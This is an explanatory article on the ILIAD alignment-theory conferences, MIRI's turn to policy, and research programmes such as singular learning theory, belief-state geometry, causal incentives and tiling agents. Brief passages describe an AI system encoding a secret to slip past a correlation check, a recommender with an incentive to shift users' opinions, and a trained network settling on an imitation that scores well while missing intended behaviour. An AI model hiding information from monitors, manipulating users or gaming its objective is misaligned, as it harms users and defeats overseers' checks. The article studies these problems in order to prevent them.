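# The ILIAD conferences and the effort to rebuild theoretical AI alignment

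## MIRI's withdrawal from alignment theory and the start of ILIAD

ILIAD is a series of conferences on the mathematics of AI alignment. The first took place in Berkeley, California, in late summer 2024 and the second in August 2025. The organisers announced a third for August 2026.

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their designers or humanity intend. Empirical alignment research, which both supporters and critics also call "prosaic", relies mainly on experiments with existing AI models. A team looks for a fault in a model, tries a remedy and measures whether the fault shrinks. Theoretical alignment research relies mainly on mathematics and conceptual work, though a theorist may test a result on a real model. For example, a theorist might ask under what conditions a system that can rewrite its own code would keep its original goals, and look for a proof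 that covers systems nobody has built.

That example belongs to agent foundations, which uses logic, decision theory and probability to study what agents are and how they reason, decide, trust and change themselves. An agent here is anything that acts to achieve goals, whether a person, a company or a program. For years the main center for this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that closed its agent foundations team in the same summer that ILIAD began.

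### MIRI's turn from research to policy

MIRI had changed course several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned with existential risk and good reasoning. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it put more of its effort into new, more engineering-heavy research directions, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote that this push had largely failed. Work on agent foundations continued on a smaller scale while he and Yudkowsky looked for a better plan.

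In January 2024 MIRI published a strategy with three objectives (policy, communications and research) and said that the first two would probably take priority over research. The policy objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems far better. Communications would support that objective by explaining the danger to officials and the public. MIRI changed its leadership along with its strategy. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reported that Malo Bourgon had moved from chief operating officer to chief executive and that Soares had become president.

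MIRI argued that alignment research was moving very slowly compared with AI development. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board. The mean was 14.6 years, and one outlier answered 52. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, which made it more plausible that developers could build world-destroying systems with few or no further algorithmic advances. MIRI thought the field understood far less than it would probably need to align a smarter-than-human system. It thought most researchers either worked on questions peripheral to the core difficulties or assumed those difficulties away, and it considered its own results insufficient too.

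A theorist cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it holds even if theory is valuable. Suppose that agent foundations is the right research but needs thirty years, and the deadline is nine years away. One more year of proofs changes little unless the deadline is first pushed back, which only governments can do. Someone who believes in theory would then have reason to work on policy. MIRI reasoned in much this way, doubting that technical research would produce results in time unless policy gave the field longer. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) had stated that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research.

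MIRI thought its new plan, policy work, was very unlikely to save the world, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. The public response to AI risk during 2023 had raised its hopes a little. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, got a more reasonable reception than MIRI expected. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

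The argument depends on its estimates of speed, which were judgements by a small group of people who largely shared a view of the problem. One colleague at MIRI disagreed with the change in direction, accepting that a push on policy could help in the short term but arguing that MIRI's real advantage was in research. This colleague wanted MIRI to draw on its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks that regulators could use to set safety standards.

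### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter*, dated 14 June, that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute. As AI capabilities advanced, the two had grown steadily more pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders said they had considered giving the team a different focus or making it a separate group under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers a project's donations. They decided that parting ways made the most sense, and thanked the team for "a true attempt to tackle one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces today".

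A lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough to last just over two years, and was hiring for its communications and technical governance teams. It also continued to support some alignment research.

A reader of the newsletter asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would stop sponsoring the research that the pause is supposed to make time for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he considered its existence a net good. This reason is different from the one about speed. If time were the only obstacle, MIRI would have had grounds to keep a small theory group going until a pause began. Bensinger's answer implies that the leadership also ranked agent foundations too low among the things worth MIRI's support.

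Some supporters of the research came to welcome the split. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that theorists should be ready in case AI tools one day greatly sped up their work, but shelved the letter after talking with the team. With their own institution, the researchers could raise their own money and set their own agenda, and would no longer be part of an organisation that had lost hope in their research. But that institution did not exist yet, and they had not agreed on a leadership structure or a common agenda. The most likely short-term solution was an umbrella organisation to host them as individuals.

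Abram Demski, a member of the team, posted *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* on 8 August 2024. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding. Discussions of the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and looking for a job had taken more. So he opened a page on Patreon, a website where people pledge regular payments, and said he would much rather have money from people who thought his work important than keep justifying it to grant-makers. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level, $50, to make up a salary. Others told him to add larger amounts. He added a $500 level, and someone promptly took it.

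People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to go on with roughly the research he was already doing, and he mainly intended to. This research, which he calls the tiling agents programme, studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe, and more broadly when one intelligence can trust another. The difficulty lies in trust rather than copying, because an agent that builds a successor at least as intelligent as itself cannot predict in detail what the successor will do. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. Demski wanted to use the results to find the conditions under which AI systems would want to keep their safety-relevant properties, and to work out when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

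Demski wanted to work less secretively. He accepted that some work should stay private, roughly work on dangerous AI capabilities, but his time at MIRI had left him with a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive research. There had always been an idea that something would happen if the team came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that secret research goes much more slowly because it lacks the feedback that public work receives, though some at MIRI disagreed. He now hoped to publish more on open forums, perhaps write academic papers, and hold some of his research calls in public.

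### The three conferences

A conference for people with interests like Demski's was due to open in Berkeley twenty days after his post. Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had announced it on 5 June 2024, nine days before the date of MIRI's newsletter. *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) does not mention the institute. The two may have heard that the team was in trouble, since the discussions had gone on for months and Garrabrant was already among their confirmed speakers. The dates alone show only that the two events happened at about the same time.

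The organisers described their theme as "ecumenical", open to several schools of theory, and their goal as "nothing less than finding the True Names of AI alignment". The term "True Names" comes from folklore and fantasy, where knowing a thing's true name gives power over it. Alignment theorists use it for a mathematical definition that captures a concept so exactly that it remains accurate even when a powerful system optimises for it.

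Most definitions are stand-ins that fail under such pressure. Suppose a designer wants an AI system's messages to reveal nothing about a secret number, and checks that the messages and the secret are uncorrelated. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so a system with a reason to leak the secret could encode it in some other pattern and still pass the check. Claude Shannon's mutual information avoids this problem because it is zero exactly when the messages and the secret are statistically independent, meaning p(m, s) = p(m)p(s) for every message m and secret s. In that case, no reader can learn anything about the secret from the messages. Theorists have no definition of "goal" or "human values" that is nearly as secure, and providing one is a very ambitious aim for a meeting of a few days.

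ILIAD ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue with shared bedrooms for 60 per cent of the participants. The organisers planned for more than 100 people and billed the event as a five-day conference, although the dates span seven. Much of it was an unconference, a meeting at which participants propose and lead the sessions. For anyone who found that prospect terrifying, as Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel put it, there were also organised sessions, including five tracks:

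- Singular learning theory, under Jesse Hoogland: Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour.
- Computational mechanics, under Paul Riechers: James Crutchfield's theory of the information a system must keep about the past to predict the future.
- Agent foundations, under Daniel Hermann.
- Causal incentives, under Tom Everitt: the use of causal diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to know, influence or control.
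- "How It All Fits Together", under John Wentworth, on where the field had come from and where it was going.

Agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, was therefore one of five tracks. Two of the others came from theories that Watanabe and Crutchfield had developed outside alignment, and Crutchfield was listed as a speaker. ILIAD gave agent foundations researchers a place to meet, but its scope was from the start much broader than the work MIRI had dropped.

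Tickets were free, and participants could ask for help with travel or lodging. In the comments on *Announcing ILIAD*, the organisers told a disappointed applicant that they had received many more applications than they had places, but gave no figure. Readers who asked what ILIAD stood for got only joking answers. The later conferences were named after two other ancient epics.

The second conference, ODYSSEY, met at Lighthaven on 25–29 August 2025 and was again a free unconference. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) added two topics to the previous year's four research programmes: safety by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the flaws in their answers, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. True Names were no longer mentioned, and the stated aim was now to "build scientific foundations for AI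 alignment". The organisers' home page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, later described the event as a conference of more than 100 people. The page's list of confirmed attendees included regulars such as Hoogland and Riechers, as well as Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theory group, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute.

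By the end of 2025 the conferences had their own organisation, also called Iliad. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications on its behalf for a much smaller meeting on the mathematics of agency, with about 35 people, planned for 2–6 March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. Matthias Dellago and someone who goes by "windows" also signed the invitation as organisers.

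*Announcing: ILIAD III: AENEID* (2026) scheduled the third conference in Iliad's main series for 3–7 August 2026, again at Lighthaven, with free tickets, participant-led sessions and 150 to 200 attendees. *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026) added a three-week introductory alignment course, to begin immediately after the conference. Iliad wrote both notices before August, so the attendance figure is a target.

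## The mathematical programmes that met at ILIAD

The research programmes at ILIAD take two approaches to alignment. Researchers in singular learning theory and computational mechanics study neural networks as engineers actually train them, looking for laws about the structure that forms inside. Researchers in causal incentives and agent foundations start from agents in general and try to prove what an agent must know, want or trust.

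### Singular learning theory

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its examples. Classical statistics mostly assumes that different parameter settings give different behaviour. Neural networks violate this assumption, so statisticians call them singular. Lakkapragada (2025) explains in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* that several standard guarantees about learning therefore don't hold for them.

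A toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b behaves the same with a = 2, b = 3 as with a = 1, b = 6, because only the product ab affects the output. If a is zero, b can take any value without changing the output. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, the mathematician Daniel Murfet described this kind of freedom as degeneracy. He said that different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy, which interests alignment researchers because measuring it may help show which solution a network has found.

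SLT makes this precise for a Bayesian learner. Such a learner never settles on one parameter setting. It spreads probability over all of them, and the spread after it has seen the data is its posterior. The free energy F of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight in the posterior (before normalisation), so the region with the lowest F holds the most probability. For n examples,

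F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss per example at the best point in the region and λ is the learning coefficient, which measures effective complexity.

The term nL penalises errors, and the other term penalises the precision with which the parameters must be set. With n examples, it is hard to distinguish two settings whose losses per example differ by less than about 1/n, so the second term depends on the volume of settings that come within 1/n of the region's best. That volume shrinks roughly as n to the power −λ, and minus its logarithm is λ log n. In an ordinary model with d parameters and no degeneracy, λ is d/2. Degeneracy lowers λ, so a network with a billion parameters may have a far smaller effective complexity than an ordinary model of the same size.

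Suppose region A contains a crude solution with L = 0.10 and λ = 20, and region B contains a more accurate but more complicated one with L = 0.09 and λ = 60. The free energies, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

| Examples (n) | F of region A | F of region B | Where the posterior sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,184 | 1,453 | A |
| 42,600 | 4,473 | 4,474 | Nearly balanced |
| 100,000 | 10,230 | 9,691 | B |

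B predicts better at every n, but the odds favour the other region until the learner has seen about 42,600 examples. The change is sudden because the odds between the regions are e raised to the difference in F. A thousand examples before the balance point, they are already more than 8,000 to 1 against B, and a thousand examples after it they are that strongly in B's favour. Physicists call such an abrupt switch a phase transition.

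If real training works similarly, a network should learn in stages, holding a simple solution for a while and then moving quickly to a more complex one. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), by Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, looked for such stages in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They estimated λ repeatedly during training by letting the parameters wander at random near their current values and recording how far the loss rose on average. They used the plateaus in λ over time to divide training into stages, which lined up with changes in ability. Their language model first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer common phrases, and later how to find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came next.

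The hoped-for use in alignment concerns training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the data distribution, and so affect the network's internal structure and its behaviour in new situations only indirectly. In the example above, suppose B is the behaviour the designers want and A is a simpler imitation that earns nearly the same score. A learner with 30,000 examples would settle on the imitation, and its low loss would give the designers little warning. Someone who could measure λ and predict the balance point would know that there were too few examples, or could choose examples that widen the gap in loss. With a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the balance point falls to about 19,800 examples.

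Timaeus, a research group founded in October 2023 to develop SLT for alignment, pursues both halves of this idea, probing the geometry of the loss to interpret a network and controlling the data to align it. The group listed scaling its SLT-derived techniques to models with billions of parameters among its successes of 2024. That removes one practical objection, but a measurement that can be run on a large model may not identify the behaviour that worries a safety team.

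The step from Bayesian learning to real training is the weak point. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which moves a single parameter setting downhill in small steps. kave and Garrett, in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, point out that SLT describes what happens as data are added, not what happens over the course of training. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability from region A to region B however far apart they are. Gradient descent has to travel there, and a ridge of high loss may block the way long after B has become the better region. Depending on where it started, it may never come near B. Stages like those in Hoogland's transformers fit the Bayesian picture, but other accounts of training also predict stages.

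Dmitry Vaintrob has a further objection that would apply even to a perfect Bayesian learner. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he agrees that the formula becomes exact as n goes to infinity, but large networks have so many parameters that the error at any realistic n could be enormous, perhaps exponential in something like the number of parameters. The exact result also requires the degeneracy to be exact. Suppose the loss is u² + 0.000001v², where u and v range between −1 and 1. With ten thousand examples, the second term is too small to detect, so v appears to be free and λ appears to be 1/2. With a hundred million examples, v matters too, and λ appears to be 1. If real networks have many nearly flat directions like v, the useful quantity is the effective λ at the current amount of data, which Watanabe's limit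 does not give.

### Computational mechanics

An SLT measurement shows how complex a solution is, but not what the solution represents. Computational mechanics offers a guess about what it represents. In Crutchfield's theory, an ideal predictor can store two histories as one memory if and only if they give the same odds for every possible future.

The standard setting is a hidden Markov model, a process that jumps at random between hidden states and emits a token at each jump. An observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a blog post about the main experiment in this programme, introduces the idea with Z1R ("zero one random"), a process with three states, S0, S1 and SR. From S0, it always emits 0 and moves to S1. From S1, it always emits 1 and moves to SR. From SR, it emits 0 or 1 with equal chance and returns to S0.

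An observer who arrives at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, the process cannot have been in S0, and it is twice as likely to have been in S1, which always emits a 1, as in SR, which does so half the time. The process has since moved from S1 to SR or from SR to S0, so the observer assigns 2/3 to SR and 1/3 to S0. If another 1 follows, the process must have been in SR and must now be in S0, so the observer knows that a 0 comes next. Each of these probability distributions over the hidden states is a belief state.

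A good predictor has to track more than the probabilities for the next token. If the first two tokens are 1 and then 0, the observer considers S0 and S1 equally likely. If they are 0 and then 1, the observer is certain of SR. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that has a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the first case and is certain to be 0 in the second. A system that merged the two belief states would predict the next token just as well, but would lose information it needs to predict the one after.

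In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Paul Riechers connected this to language models using a result that follows from a 2001 paper by Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield. Developers train a language model only to predict the next token. A predictor that does this perfectly at every step, carrying its memory forward, must retain all the information the past contains about the whole future. Riechers saw this as a way past the debate over whether language models have "world models" or are "stochastic parrots", since researchers can work out what successful next-token prediction requires and then look for it.

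The argument does not settle whether transformers store a full belief state. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens in its input, so in principle it could reconstruct what it needs each time without ever storing one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues investigated the question empirically in a 2024 conference paper with the same title as the post.

They plotted each belief state, a set of three probabilities that add up to one, as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Z1R produces only seven points. Another three-state process, Mess3, emits unremarkable-looking strings of the letters A, B and C, but its belief states form an intricate fractal in the triangle. The team trained a transformer on these strings without giving it any information about the hidden states. They then recorded its residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer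 carries from layer to layer for each token. When they fitted a linear map from those numbers to the belief states that an ideal observer would hold, the mapped points reproduced the fractal. They also tested a process in which, as in Z1R, different belief states can give the same odds for the next token. The transformer still represented these belief states differently, though the team had to combine several layers to recover the differences.

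The map had to be linear for the result to mean much, because a flexible enough decoder could have computed the fractal from the letters itself. The experiment gave good evidence that small transformers represent belief states, partly because theory had predicted a strange and specific shape in advance. However, the team knew which belief states to look for because they had written the hidden Markov model, and nobody has such a model for human language.

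Later work improved the theory and made the tests more realistic. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) addressed the mismatch between an observer who updates step by step and a transformer that processes its tokens in parallel. They found that attention, which lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, performs a constrained form of the ideal update, and that this constraint explains the shapes in the intermediate layers. Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Riechers lead, emphasised in a progress report that the geometry comes from updating beliefs about the generator. This updating is usually far more complicated than the generator itself, so simple data can produce elaborate internal structure.

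Other researchers have looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary text. A search for triangle-like geometry in Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, produced several candidates, but prediction and intervention gave consistent results for only one. The researchers presented that result as preliminary. In another experiment, a language model had to infer the mean and spread of a stream of numbers, and its internal representations of these values lay on smooth curved surfaces. Reading such a surface requires several linear probes, each covering a small patch.

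Curvature matters for alignment because many methods for steering a model add a fixed direction to its activations, which may push them off the curved surface into a state that corresponds to no belief. More broadly, researchers hope to know in advance what form a belief takes inside a network, so that they can check what a model has inferred, for example about whether its developers are testing it. The work on three-state processes is still far from that goal.

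### Causal incentives

An overseer who could read a model's beliefs would still want to know its incentives. Researchers on causal incentives study these with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark an agent's decision and its reward.

Suppose a system chooses which posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks. In a causal diagram of this system, an arrow runs from the posts to the user's opinions, because reading posts can change them, and another runs from the opinions to the clicks. A path therefore runs from the decision through the opinions to the reward, so the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions, since a user with more extreme views might click more. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a single decision, an optimal agent has no reason to control a variable if no path runs from the decision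 through that variable to the reward. They also proved that if there is such a path, the agent has a reason to control the variable in at least one environment consistent with the diagram.

A designer can therefore remove an incentive by redrawing the diagram. For example, the system could be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's opinions before they saw the posts. The posts might still change people's minds by accident, but this would no longer increase the system's reward. The method depends on the diagram being accurate and the trained system pursuing the reward shown in it, and neither is easy to check when the system is a large language model.

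Jonathan Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, worked in the opposite direction, asking what one can infer about an agent from its competence. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), they proved that if an agent continues to make nearly optimal decisions when its environment changes in many different ways, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An optimal agent must have learned an exact one. The proof is constructive and shows how an outsider can work out the causal relationships by gradually altering the environment and noting where the agent changes its decision. It covers tasks in which the decision affects the agent's reward but none of the other variables.

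In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and two colleagues studied agents that pursue goals with many steps. An outsider can use such an agent's choices to estimate how often an action leads to a certain result. The outsider offers the agent a choice between making the result happen at most k times in n attempts and making it happen more than k times, then repeats the offer with other values of k. A competent agent switches its choice when k/n is close to the true frequency, so the switch provides an estimate of that frequency. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals. By contrast, an agent that considers only its next step need not have a world model.

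For alignment, these results offer a way to extract a capable agent's world model from its pattern of choices, without inspecting its internals. They also count against the idea that developers could make a very general agent safer by building it without a world model. But they don't show where in the network this information sits, or whether it has anything like the neat form of a belief state.

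### Agent foundations and the tiling problem

Most of this work assumes that the agent stays the same, but Abram Demski's work on tiling studies agents that can modify themselves. The name comes from comparing the generations of such an agent to tiles that repeat a pattern.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why the obvious design for a self-improving agent fails. The agent takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot foresee each of the successor's actions, so it needs a general principle that any action the axioms prove safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out. A consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The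 agent would therefore have to verify every future action in advance, which it cannot do. It can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation reasons less powerfully than the one before.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a partial way round this in 2016 with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities improve with computing time, enough that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. They proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, it gives a claim a high probability on the assumption that it will do so later. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the trust is probabilistic and never amounts to proof.

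That solves the problem for beliefs, but an agent that rewrites itself must also trust its successor's goals and decisions. In a reply to a reader of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski explained that his version requires only some properties to carry over, so an AI might keep those relevant to safety and radically change everything else. A theorem about preserving those properties is of little use until somebody can define them, and Demski considers confusion about concepts such as human values the bottleneck for AI safety as a whole.

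In 2025, *Announcing ILIAD2* added two topics that concern how people supervise AI, debate and scalable oversight. In one approach to scalable oversight, AI assistants split a long piece of work into parts small enough for a person to check. Debate relies on a false answer being harder to defend than to attack. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei argued in 2018, by analogy with complexity theory, that a judge with limited computing power could settle far harder questions by watching an ideal debate than by checking an answer directly.

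### Common ground, and the difference between Timaeus and Simplex

Researchers in all these programmes specify a type of system, such as a Bayesian learner, a perfect predictor, a robust agent or a reasoner that acts on proofs, and derive what must be true of every system of that type. Real systems satisfy the conditions only approximately, and some conclusions weaken much faster than others as a system departs from the ideal. Richens and Everitt built a margin of error into their theorems. In SLT, researchers disagree about how large the error is for a large network.

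The programmes study different things. The curriculum of Iliad's April 2026 training course reflected this, with SLT under learning, belief-state geometry under interpretability, agent foundations under agency and debate under safety guarantees. None of the twenty modules had causal incentives in its title, though one covered world models.

Timaeus and Simplex are the closest pair. Both treat alignment as a problem for fundamental science, and both start from a mature mathematical theory. Researchers at both think the structure of the data determines much of the structure inside the network. They have also shared people. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the co-organiser of ILIAD, co-wrote the belief-state paper and listed Timaeus as one of his affiliations.

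Timaeus looks for that structure in the parameters, which change during training but stay fixed while the model runs. Simplex looks for it in the activations, which change with every token the model reads. For a transformer trained on Mess3, a researcher at Simplex can predict the fractal before training begins, but can't work out from the theory of optimal prediction how many examples the network will need or what cruder solutions it will learn first. A researcher at Timaeus could follow λ through training and perhaps see when the network moves to a better solution, but couldn't tell from that curve alone that the solution was a fractal.

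## The organisers' plan for a lasting field, and who paid for it

ILIAD's organisers wanted researchers in very different branches of mathematics to read and correct one another's work throughout the year, not just during a week-long conference, and they thought the field needed a journal for this. Iliad (2025) argued that academic journals and conferences were not good venues for abstract, conceptual and long-term research on alignment. Much of the early work had appeared at MIRI and on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. By 2025 far more people were working on AI safety, at machine learning conferences and inside companies, but mostly on near-term questions that experiments could answer. Iliad considered this focus partly reasonable, since capable models guide theory and allow useful tests.

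The Alignment Journal, which grew out of this effort in 2026, criticised each of the existing venues. Traditional journals are slow and often lack people who know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability, and their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. Workshops filter submissions poorly and offer no formal publication to help a researcher's career. Forum posts can reach everyone in an hour, but experts closely read only the most popular ones.

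Iliad also saw substantial truth in many of the complaints that academics and alignment researchers make about each other, though it thought people often aimed them at the wrong targets. Some academics consider alignment research sloppy and say that people in the field reinvent known results, neglect earlier literature, avoid the strongest criticism and lapse into hubris. Some alignment researchers consider academics slow, incremental and too impressed by credentials, and accuse them of avoiding the hard problems and failing to criticise misleading work in public.

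The case for a new venue is stronger for some of ILIAD's research programmes than for others. The belief-state paper and Richens and Everitt's theorem on causal world models both appeared at leading machine learning conferences. When a reader asked what it would accept, Iliad replied that it generally wanted to avoid topics that good journals already covered, which it thought included almost all interpretability. The case is strongest for work like Demski's on self-trust, which doesn't involve training a model or improving on a benchmark.

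### The Proceedings of ILIAD

Iliad was encouraged by the examples of game theory and cybernetics, fields that it thought an early conference and a follow-up journal had helped to start or speed up. These two successes don't show how many fields founded a journal and faded anyway. Several people warned the organisers that a journal would take an enormous amount of work. The organisers tried a small version at the first conference, which about 120 people attended, and published nine workshop papers.

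This took the organisers more than eight months, which they called silly, especially if advanced AI might arrive soon. They asked each author to review two other submissions, assigned at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The organisers had little experience of running reviews, struggled to apply a consistent standard and had other priorities. They had worried most that too few people would submit, but enough did, and they thought the overall quality was good. Because reviewers were assigned at random, this is a weaker endorsement than a specialist journal's would be.

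For the second issue, attached to the ODYSSEY conference, Iliad aimed to complete reviews within two months. It offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an unusually good one, whether or not the verdict was favourable. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract" to appear beside the authors' abstract. Journal readers normally learn only that a paper was accepted, so most of what the reviewers learned is lost. A reviewer abstract explains the paper's strengths, gaps and relation to earlier work, so that readers can decide whether to spend time on it.

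Each paper cost about $850 to review, which covered an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the reviewer abstract. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference. The editors couldn't tell how much of the early speed was due to the payments and how much to the conference deadline. They had feared quarrels over the reviewer abstracts, but there were very few.

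Three of the papers accepted for the second issue, which the Alignment Journal later reproduced in abstract, give an idea of the range. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* asks when a network with random parameters behaves like a random function, giving unrelated outputs for different inputs. In a very wide network, the answer depends on the activation function φ, which transforms the signals at each layer. If two inputs produce uncorrelated standard Gaussian signals u and v at one layer, then in the simplest case their correlation at the next is

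(E[φ(u)])² / E[φ(u)²]

where E denotes an average. This is zero only if φ has an average of zero. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of 1/√(2π) and an average square of 1/2, so the correlation jumps from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. The function tanh keeps it at zero because its positive and negative values cancel. The function must also be nonlinear, since a linear one would preserve any correlation the inputs already had.

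The result matters because judging whether a coincidence is suspicious requires knowing how often it would happen by chance. Suppose a network has 20 binary inputs and 10 outputs, each equally likely to be positive or negative. A random function would produce all-negative outputs for about 1,000 of the roughly one million possible inputs. If a network never does, something in its structure is probably responsible. The paper's conjecture, adapted from one by the Alignment Research Center, is that a concise explanation always exists in such cases. If so, a full account of how a network works ought to include that explanation, which would give interpretability researchers a definite target. The anonymous reviewer called the mathematical result a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results.

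Demski's paper concerns updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. He asks when such an agent would keep its decision theory rather than rewrite itself. A trick problem could reward agents for abandoning the theory, so he first defines a fair problem, roughly one that rewards or penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He then proves that, in certain fair problems, an agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. A second theorem gives conditions under which that expectation is correct. His reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and anyone hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He thought the paper's contribution was to clarify the concepts.

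*A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence* models how a predictor of limited size should divide its capacity between circuits that each serve one task and circuits that use more capacity but help with all tasks. Below a threshold size, the best choice is to have only single-task circuits. Above it, a large share of capacity suddenly goes to general ones. Rif A. Saurous, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that the model doesn't include any learning, and that nobody yet knows which parameter values are realistic.

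The reviewers were more candid about the limits of these papers than authors usually are. The three abstracts would give a newcomer a fairly accurate idea of the work. The papers contain careful definitions and modest theorems, which are still far from ready to apply to a deployed system.

### The Alignment Journal

Authors can publish work from the Proceedings elsewhere, but the Alignment Journal is archival. Its version of a paper is the permanent one, and authors cannot publish the paper again in another journal or conference, though they must post a preprint. A paper there is therefore worth more on a CV, but researchers must commit their work to a journal that has no reputation yet.

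Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors, run operations, and a board of eight senior editors makes the scholarly decisions. The board includes Daniel Murfet, now head of research at Timaeus, and Vanessa Kosoy of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), who looks for provable guarantees that a learning agent is safe. It also includes senior academics such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist on OpenAI's safety team who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Academics used to dismiss the field as sloppy, so attracting these people is an achievement.

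The Alignment Journal's editors want papers whose main claim "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem, an impossibility result, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" can meet this test. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The Mess3 experiment would presumably qualify, because Shai and Riechers's team derived the fractal from theory before looking for it. The editors would reject without review a paper that merely reported odd shapes inside a language model, as well as new benchmarks and most position papers. They particularly want negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, provided the paper explains the failure.

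A paper must be correct, offer insight, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. It doesn't have to be strictly novel, so a good synthesis or a translation of results from another field can qualify.

The journal kept the reviewer abstracts and planned to pay much more than the Proceedings had, roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page and doubles this for an excellent review. It then adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for the abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and chosen for the abstract, would earn $1,500. The editors considered an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They acknowledged that editors might favour their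 friends when awarding bonuses, and that some government researchers and foreign students cannot accept payment.

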